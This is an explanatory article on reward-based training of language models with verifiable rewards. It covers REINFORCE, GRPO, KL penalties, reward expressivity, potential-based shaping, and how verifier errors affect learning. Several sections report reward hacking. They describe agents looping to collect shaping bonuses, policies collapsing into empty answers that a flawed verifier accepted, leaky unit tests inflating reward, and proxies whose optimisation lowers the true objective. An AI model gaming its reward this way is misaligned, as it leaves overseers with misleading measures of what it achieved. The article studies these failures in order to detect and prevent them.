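# When reward-based training succeeds on a well-specified objective

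## Reward-based training and what counts as success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a numerical score (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody shows it the right action in advance, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with its answer. Engineers have applied the method to backgammon, Go, robot control and energy storage. More recently, AI developers have used it to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, above all in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. This last use is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that it now underpins most open reasoning models.

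Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and they want to know how much a correct reward helps. If a correct reward is enough, the task is to write one; if not, someone also has to check the training and the resulting system. The answer depends partly on what counts as successful training.

### The training loop

Suppose a language model has to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 6 and 8. The model writes four answers. One ends in 10, which is right. The others end in 14 (it added the sides), 100 (it left out the square root) and 5.3 (it subtracted the squares). A verifier, here a few lines of code that compare the final number with an answer key, gives the first answer 1 and the other three 0. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make answers like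 the first more probable and answers like the others less probable. This process repeats with new problems for thousands of rounds.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran this loop at scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a base model, which had learned from text but had no reward-based training. At each of 10,400 steps, they sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Their code gave equal reward for a correct final answer and for the required layout. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, from an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

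The model is called a *policy*, $\pi$, and it gives each possible action a probability. The general setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state and reward, which depend only on the current state and action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward. Often each reward is multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

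The triangle problem fits this scheme. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next word or word-piece, and every reward is 0 until the verifier scores the finished answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the return from every word is the same final 1 or 0, so we can treat the whole answer as a single action. The problem then has one step, with a prompt, a response and a reward. We can't simplify chess this way, because the opponent replies after every move.

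### The objective and its gradient

For the one-step case, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define the quantity that training tries to raise as the expected reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{x} \mu(x) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\mu(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$ from the training questions, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers it with $y$, and $r$ is the reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, $J$ is the policy's pass rate averaged over the questions.

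To raise $J$, the training program needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights increases $J$ fastest. Nobody can differentiate an answer key. The REINFORCE rule gets round this with an identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own answers:

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,]$$

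The term $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change to the weights that makes answer $y$ more probable. The program samples some answers, computes this change for each, multiplies it by the reward and averages the results. An answer with reward 1 contributes its full change to the average, while one with reward 0 contributes nothing and loses probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

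In a toy version, a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of the right answer, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.25$, the gradient is about 0.19, and one step with a learning rate of 1 raises $p$ to about 0.29. At $p = 0.001$, the gradient is about 0.001, and the same step barely changes $p$.

Williams (1992) introduced REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. His version multiplies by $r - b$ instead of $r$, where the baseline $b$ is a reference level such as the average of past rewards. Answers that beat the baseline gain probability, and answers below it lose some. He proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward and that, with one learning rate for all weights, it is exactly proportional to the gradient. The proof does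 not establish where repeated updates end up.

### Comparing answers within a group

Much current work on language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO takes its baseline from the other answers to the same question. Let $m$ be the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of $G$ answers. The *advantage* of answer $i$, whose reward is $r_i$, is

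$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

and this number takes the place of the reward in the update. In the triangle example the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives 1.5 and $-0.5$.) Every word of an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a sound first line in a wrong solution loses probability along with the mistake that followed it.

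If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct verifier.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. If 8 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1; if only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. GRPO therefore follows a reweighted version of the gradient of $J$.

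### The KL penalty

Many training recipes charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the base model. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which averages the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the trained policy's answers. Huang and colleagues write the penalised objective as

$$J_\eta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \frac{K}{\eta}, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\,]$$

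where $\pi_0$ is the base model, $K$ is the divergence from it, and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty.

Suppose the base model solves the triangle problem 25% of the time and training raises this to 90%, with no change in the relative odds among the right answers or among the wrong ones. The divergence is then about 0.95. At DeepSeekMath's weight of 0.04, the penalty is 0.038, much smaller than the 0.65 gain in reward. At a weight of 1, the penalty would exceed the gain, and the base model would score higher than the trained model on the penalised objective. So a policy can be optimal on the penalised objective and still fall well short on $J$.

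Training recipes differ in whether and how they penalize a model for moving away from a reference model. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for language models, explains that the original form of GRPO puts this penalty in the training loss rather than in the rewards. DeepSeek-R1's recipe gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could move far from the base model in stages. *AgentMath* (2025) dropped the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

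### Four meanings of "it worked"

Someone who reports that such training worked may be making any of these claims:

1. The measured reward rose.
2. The policy is near the best possible on the intended objective, meaning what the designer wants achieved. Huang and colleagues call a policy $\varepsilon$-optimal when $J^* - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon$, where $J^*$ is the highest expected reward that any policy could reach. This covers the intended objective only if the reward measures it correctly.
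3. Other runs give the same result. A run is one complete training from start to finish, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices.
4. The behaviour holds outside training.

A model's average reward can rise while its performance remains far from the best possible. If the pass rate on triangle problems goes from 25% to 50%, the reward has doubled, but the model still fails half the time. With partial credit, the reward can rise even as right answers become rarer. Suppose the verifier gives 0.5 to an answer that stops at $c^2 = 100$, and the designer really does value such an answer at half a solution. At the start, 20% of answers are right, 40% stop halfway and 40% are worthless, for an average reward of 0.4. Later, 1% are right, 98% stop halfway and 1% are worthless. The average reward is now 0.5, but right answers are so rare that the model seldom produces one for training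 to reinforce. Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can happen with REINFORCE. In a problem they construct, the reward rises steadily while the best response becomes exponentially rare, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. Their proof doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary training.

If the designer wanted finished solutions and gave the half point only as a training aid, the same figures show a fall from 20% to 1%. For this reason, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a paper on training models to write programs with machine-checkable proofs, plots the training reward beside the share of held-out tasks (tasks kept out of training) that pass in full. On one task, that share rose from 3.1%, when nearly all the reward came from partial proofs, to 68.8%. Partial credit worked as a training aid there, but the reward curve alone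 could not have shown this. Verifier errors can also make training reward diverge from held-out results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy hardly changed.

One seed may end near a perfect score on the triangle problems while another, with the same code and questions, never improves. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get every answer wrong in about 85% of groups of 16 attempts, and those groups give no update, so whether a run picks up the solution early can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the verifier wrongly accepted. That verifier was a language model with an exploitable weakness, so the result shows how far seeds can diverge but not how often they would under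 a correct verifier.

**Every run good, on the training questions.** Let every triangle in training have a right angle. Ten runs out of ten reach 99%, and all ten models have learned to apply Pythagoras to any triangle. Now set the angle between the sides of 6 and 8 to 60 degrees. The third side is about 7.2, and all ten models answer 10. The verifier made no mistake at any point; the training questions simply never separated the general skill from the special case. (Researchers speak of goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in the new situation but pursues something other than the intended objective.)

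"Outside training" means little until somebody says which outside. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes it exact by keeping the reward and swapping the questions:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{Q}}(\pi) = \sum_{x} \mathcal{Q}_0(x) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_0$ is the new distribution of prompts. A fresh sample from $\mathcal{Q}_0$ gives an estimate of this number, provided that the verifier still works on the new prompts, and the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Small test sets are correspondingly coarse. Those in the program-proving experiments held between 58 and 129 tasks, so a movement of one point was one or two tasks.

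The evidence on this claim is mixed. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the final version of the model reached a higher training reward of 0.752, but its reward on held-out problems fell to 0.539. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared ways of choosing training problems and found a correlation of −0.18 across runs between training reward and later test accuracy. The selection with the lowest training reward, 0.265, gave the best score on the school-maths test GSM8K. A model that trains on harder problems earns less reward while it learns, so the correlation is a reason not to compare training rewards across different problem sets, but a much weaker reason not to watch the reward within one run. By contrast, DeepSeekMath's reward-based training used only questions related to two English benchmarks, and the model improved on every benchmark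 in the evaluation, including Chinese ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME figures above, remained weak at writing and open-domain questions, which its training had not covered.

### Fixed, well-specified, reliable

An objective is *fixed* when the rule that assigns rewards and the distribution of questions stay the same throughout training. Williams's theorem requires a fixed objective. If either one changes, the expected reward depends on the training step as well as the weights, and there is no single $J$ to maximize.

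A reward is *well-specified* when it ranks policies in the same order as the intended objective, at least among the policies that training can reach. Gupta and Joshi separate the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier emits, and they point out that defining the intended reward already involves a choice. For example, a model may guess the correct answer, 10, and receive a reward of 1. That reward is correct if the designer wants correct final numbers, but an error if the designer wants valid reasoning.

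Training is *reliable* when a run with a new random seed very probably ends with performance close to the best possible on the intended objective. This definition does not cover questions from outside the training distribution, which need a separate test.

Someone who runs or judges such training can check the conditions in the order in which they arise, since a fault early on spoils whatever comes after it:

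1. The reward states the task.
2. The verifier issues that reward without errors that the policy can learn to exploit.
3. Reward and verifier stay fixed while the model changes.
4. The base model produces rewarded answers often enough for training to find them (the property that theorists measure as coverage).
5. The update rule leads from there to a near-optimal policy or, on hard optimisation problems, a search method finds the solution.
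6. Repeated runs agree.
7. All this still holds at the scale of large language models.
8. The trained model pursues the intended objective in situations that training did not contain.

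## Writing a reward that states the task

A designer has to turn an aim into a numerical reward. For the triangle problem, one line of code does this. A household robot or a self-driving taxi is harder to score, and for some tasks no reward of the usual kind works.

### What a reward can express

Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that we can treat whatever we mean by a goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

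To test this, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, first ask what a task is. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something. Alice can state her wish in three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which should score higher than every policy outside the set;
- a partial ordering of policies, for example some great, some good and some bad, with no opinion about the rest;
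- a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, the halfway point within twenty".

Bob receives a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. For each of the three forms, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Its state is its position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If the robot may start in any cell and some reward makes all four policies optimal, then all four moves are optimal in every cell. A robot that zigzags therefore also makes only optimal moves and earns as much reward as one that walks straight. The reward cannot distinguish them because neither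 the position nor the move contains the previous direction.

The remedy is to add the previous direction to the state and reward the agent for repeating it. Language models already have something similar, since their state is all the text so far and a reward on the finished answer can depend on anything in it. But a reward on single answers can't specify some properties of the policy across many answers. Suppose a model should reply "heads" and "tails" equally often, and let $p$ be the probability of "heads". The expected reward is $p\,r(\text{heads}) + (1-p)\,r(\text{tails})$, which is linear in $p$. Either the best value of $p$ is 0 or 1, or all values are equally good, so no reward on single answers can make $p = 1/2$ the only optimum.

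Tasks that no reward can express are fairly common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. Random sets of policies are probably stranger than the tasks people care about, so these rates don't apply in practice. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either builds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but the algorithm needs a full description of the environment. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

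Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, look for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may differ from one transition to another, represents the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

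1. *Completeness.* Given any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence.* If A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery between B and C.
4. *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
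5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same transition $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1.

The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility $u$ for every history. We could already pay the agent the change in $u$ at each step, but computing that payment may require the whole history. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because it gives

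$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the transition $t$ in front. The same-direction task breaks this axiom. After a step left, the designer prefers another step left to a step up. After a step up, the preference is the other way round, and no factor $\gamma(t) \ge 0$ can turn a preference round.

A limit on an average breaks independence. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns 50 and uses 8, while plan B earns 90 and uses 12. The designer prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now let a coin toss keep the taxi parked on half of all days. Plan A then earns 25 and uses 4 on average, while plan B earns 45 and uses 6. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers B. A single reward can include a penalty for energy use, but that states a different task, because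 the taxi will then exceed 10 units whenever the fares outweigh the penalty.

Completeness is the axiom that philosophers are most likely to reject. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that reward functions can encode only goals whose parts we can always compare and measure on one scale. Using several rewards at once would be more expressive. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional reward. But training raises a single number, so somebody must still decide how to trade the rewards against each other.

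None of these difficulties arise when a problem has one right answer, because a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for anything else specifies the task completely.

### Paying for success or for progress

A reward that arrives only on success is *sparse*. It is easy to get right but can be hard to learn from. A robot that wanders at random over a large grid may almost never reach the goal, and attempts that all earn 0 don't show which actions were better. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. The reward then both defines the task and guides the agent towards completing it, and the agent may learn to collect the progress rewards without completing the task.

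Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on shaping.

The arithmetic is easy to follow on a grid of three by three cells. The robot starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner four steps away, and arriving pays 10 and ends the episode. Let $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot that walks straight to the goal collects $10 \times 0.99^3 \approx 9.70$. Now add a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal, with no charge for stepping away. The direct walk earns four bonuses and rises to 13.64. A robot that steps forward and back for ever earns a bonus on every second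 step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.25$$

Under this reward the robot does better by never arriving. A stronger learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot have this effect. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be an estimate of how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

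$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every state in between contributes its potential twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, so the sum telescopes. If the final state has potential 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the episode never ends, and $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing and the result is the same. For every policy $\pi$, then,

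$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

where $J'$ is the expected return with the bonus. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount. The best policy stays best, and so does the order of all the others, which means that a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is equally close to optimal under the original one.

On the grid, let $\Phi(s)$ be minus the number of steps to the goal. The first step forward now gives a reward of $0.99 \times (-3) + 4 = 1.03$, and the step back gives $0.99 \times (-4) + 3 = -0.96$. Repeating the two steps forever gives a discounted total of exactly 4, which is $-\Phi(s_0)$. Standing still gives 0.04 per step, which also adds up to a discounted total of 4.

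| Behaviour | Goal reward only | Bonus for steps forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.70 | 13.64 | 13.70 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 50.25 | 4.00 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may use another kind of bonus successfully, but has no general guarantee that the best policy will stay the same.

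The proof depends on how episodes end. If a cliff and a goal both end the episode, both need potential 0. A time limit, which is easier to overlook, leaves $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ in the sum, so the agent is rewarded for whichever state it is in when time runs out.

The half point for stopping at $c^2 = 100$ in the triangle problem has a similar flaw if the designer wants only finished solutions. In potential-based form (with $\gamma = 1$), reaching that line would earn 0.5 and ending the answer there would lose it. A correct solution would still total 1 and every other answer 0. This cancellation also limits how much such a bonus can help when the update uses only an answer's total reward.

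A good potential can speed up methods that learn from each step. Klassen points out that if $\Phi(s)$ equals the best return obtainable from $s$, the agent need only compare immediate rewards to find the best move. In practice, designers use an estimate. For a grid on which moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that a learner with $\Phi$ added to its initial Q-values makes the same updates as one that starts without it and receives the bonus. The bonus therefore acts as an initial estimate and doesn't change the task.

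### How often experts get it wrong

Most designers try a reward, watch what happens and adjust it, rather than working from a potential. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole in it.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for an hour each. The participants were 17 doctoral students, 12 master's students or undergraduates, and one postdoctoral researcher, all of whom had research experience in reinforcement learning or had passed an in-depth course. The task was a small grid world, Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance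 of becoming thirsty again at each step. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have stated the task correctly. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped theirs, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the best policy for the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were correct. The figure fell to 47% when they were in opposite corners, so a designer who tested an easy layout could easily miss the error.

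The recordings suggest a cause. About 83% of the participants said, in effect, that a better state should have a higher reward, but only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The agent maximises the sum, so a state with a small reward that it can occupy forever may be worth more than a state with a large reward that it must incur penalties to reach.

The study also tested whether designers fit their rewards to one algorithm. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN for one that scored 1,031. But "clearly better" only required a gain of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, which is four more well-fed steps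 per 200-step episode, and each participant had three chances to reach it, one per algorithm. The 68% is therefore better evidence that the choice of reward and the choice of algorithm interact than of how much performance designers typically lose.

A computational experiment in the same paper supports this. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). Part of this change is not overfitting, because the discount factor is part of the objective and changing it can change the best policy. The comparison between algorithms avoids that problem. Across 107 rewards that participants had written and that were correct in easy layouts,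 five of the six correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth, between the related algorithms PPO and A2C, was 0.25.

The study used one grid world and a one-hour session with mostly students, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate of professional teams. The result is worrying mainly because the task was so easy. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as an adjustable setting that helps the algorithm learn. The original statement then remains available to check results against.

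### When one reward can stand in for another

If the reward in use differs from the true one, a designer would like to know that raising it can at least do no harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

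so that the two rewards rank the pair in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a policy change that raises one can never lower the other.

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the reward used in training, the proxy, rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two together are worth twice as much. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, it never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one.

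This holds only while the robot follows a fixed plan. If a robot cleans only the attic, on a randomly chosen half of all days, its proxy reward and true reward are both 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues consider sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning at least one policy together with all its near neighbours. They prove that if two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same score, then they rank all the policies in it identically. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, so no proxy on that set is both simpler than the true reward and never misleading.

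For a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, the proof takes a few lines. Write the true rewards of the responses as a vector and subtract their mean, which gives $r$. Do the same with the proxy rewards to get $q$. Start from a policy that gives every response some probability, and shift the probabilities slightly in the direction

$$v = \frac{q}{|q|} - \frac{r}{|r|}$$

The entries of $v$ sum to zero, so the probabilities still sum to one. If $\theta$ is the angle between $q$ and $r$, the proxy changes in proportion to $v \cdot q = |q|(1-\cos\theta)$ and the true reward in proportion to $v \cdot r = -|r|(1-\cos\theta)$. The proxy therefore rises while the true reward falls unless $\theta = 0$, which means that the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

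### Does training reach the bad policies?

The theorem covers every stochastic policy, while training visits only a few. Skalse and colleagues show that it still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets contains an open set. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, where every true reward has a different, non-constant proxy that is unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this exception. It calls the definition of unhackability particularly strict and proves a pair of rewards unhackable on a set of only two policies: the reference policy and the optimal policy for one of the rewards. The two rewards therefore can't rank those policies in opposite orders, but they may still disagree about the policies that training passes through between them.

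Large language models fall between these cases. A model has billions of weights, but the number of possible responses is vastly larger, so the policies it can express form a lower-dimensional subset of all policies. This subset contains no open set, so the theorem does not apply to it. Skalse and colleagues give two examples showing that the theorem's conclusion holds for some infinite sets of this kind and fails for others.

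The objection is stronger if we consider the direction of training. The proof above needed a step in the worst possible direction, but training follows the proxy's gradient. For a small step, the true reward changes in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, so it rises as long as the angle between them is below 90 degrees. A pair of rewards counts as hackable at any angle above zero, so a proxy anywhere between zero and 90 degrees is hackable but still helps, at least for the moment.

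The angle can change as the policy changes, though. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by others in which the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings with hand-made proxies. The experimenters built those proxies to study reward hacking, so five in nine doesn't estimate the usual rate. The result does show that a hackable reward often causes no damage, and Skalse and colleagues also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

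So the theorem means that designers can't rely on a simple proxy to be safe whatever the training does, but it doesn't show that every imperfect reward will fail. A designer has to find out whether reversals occur among the policies that training is likely to reach.

### Looking for reversals before training

The definition of hackability suggests a test that needs no training run:

1. Write down the true measure of success, even if it is too sparse or too expensive to train on. If nobody can write it as a rule, people can judge sample behaviour directly. (A reward model trained on such judgements brings further problems once the policy changes.)
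2. List policies that differ sharply: a good one, a mediocre one, and several degenerate ones. Typical degenerate policies do nothing, repeat one rewarded step for ever, stop just short of the goal, end the episode early or give the same answer to every question.
3. Work out the total each policy earns over a whole episode, by the true measure and by the reward.
4. Compare the two rankings. Any pair in opposite order is a reversal, and the most serious are those in which a bad policy earns the highest reward.

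One of the rewards in the study by Booth and colleagues shows how little work this can take. The participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. Each number looks sensible. On the smaller of the study's two grids, food and water are at most nine steps apart. In a lucky round trip at that distance, the agent walks nine steps to the food without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps, and walks nine steps back, hungry and thirsty. It earns $9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1 = 3.7$ in 28 steps.

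| Policy | Share of steps not hungry | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky round trips between water and food | 36% | 0.13 |
| Stay at the water and drink | 0% | 0.30 |
| Stand still, hungry and thirsty | 0% | −1.00 |

The agent that never eats earns more than twice as much reward as the one that does the task, even when every trip goes well. Booth and colleagues confirmed that drinking indefinitely is the best policy under this reward. If food and water were only three steps apart, the same lucky trip would earn 0.49 per step, and the agent that never eats would no longer earn more. The comparison therefore has to cover the hardest layouts as well as the easy ones.

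The test can find reversals only between the policies listed. To extend the list, one can do a short trial run, score the behaviour that earned the most reward by the true measure, and add it to the table. A reward that passes the test states the criterion correctly, but the program that applies it may still make mistakes.

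## Testing the verifier for errors

The answer key for the triangle problem lists 10. If the model writes √100 and the verifier compares strings, a correct answer earns 0, which is a *false negative*. If the model writes "between 10 and 14" and the verifier only searches for "10", a wrong answer earns 1, which is a *false positive*. The false negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, and the false positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

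### What random errors do to the learning signal

Suppose first that errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is Youden's index,

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

which shares its letter with the expected reward $J(\pi)$ but is a different quantity. If $r^*$ is the reward an answer deserves and $\tilde r$ is the reward the verifier gives, then

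$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

Every answer receives the constant $\rho^+$, so the training program removes it by subtracting the group's mean, which leaves the correct signal multiplied by $J$.

If a verifier has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 30%, then $J = 0.68$. A model that solves the triangle problem 25% of the time then earns an average reward of $0.25 \times 0.70 + 0.75 \times 0.02 = 0.19$. Correct answers earn 0.51 more than this on average, and wrong answers earn 0.17 less. With a perfect verifier, these gaps would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the verifier's errors shrink both to 68% of their size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is a little smaller here (0.39 instead of 0.43), so its updates keep about 75% of their size.

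If the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, the same verifier gives 74% of its rewards to wrong answers. Training still moves in the right direction on average, because a correct answer is 35 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. But each group contains only a few answers, so many individual updates will point the wrong way.

When $J = 0$, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and more training doesn't help. When $J < 0$, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and training makes the model worse.

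Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast this happens. In their simplest case, the policy's probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign decides whether $p$ falls to 0 or rises to 1. As long as $J$ is positive, noise should change the speed of learning but not where it ends.

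To test the effect of verifier errors, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the verifier's verdicts. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
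| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction near zero fits the theory well. The experiment doesn't test the claim about the endpoint, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. With a KL penalty, the theory itself predicts a lasting gap whose size depends on $J$.

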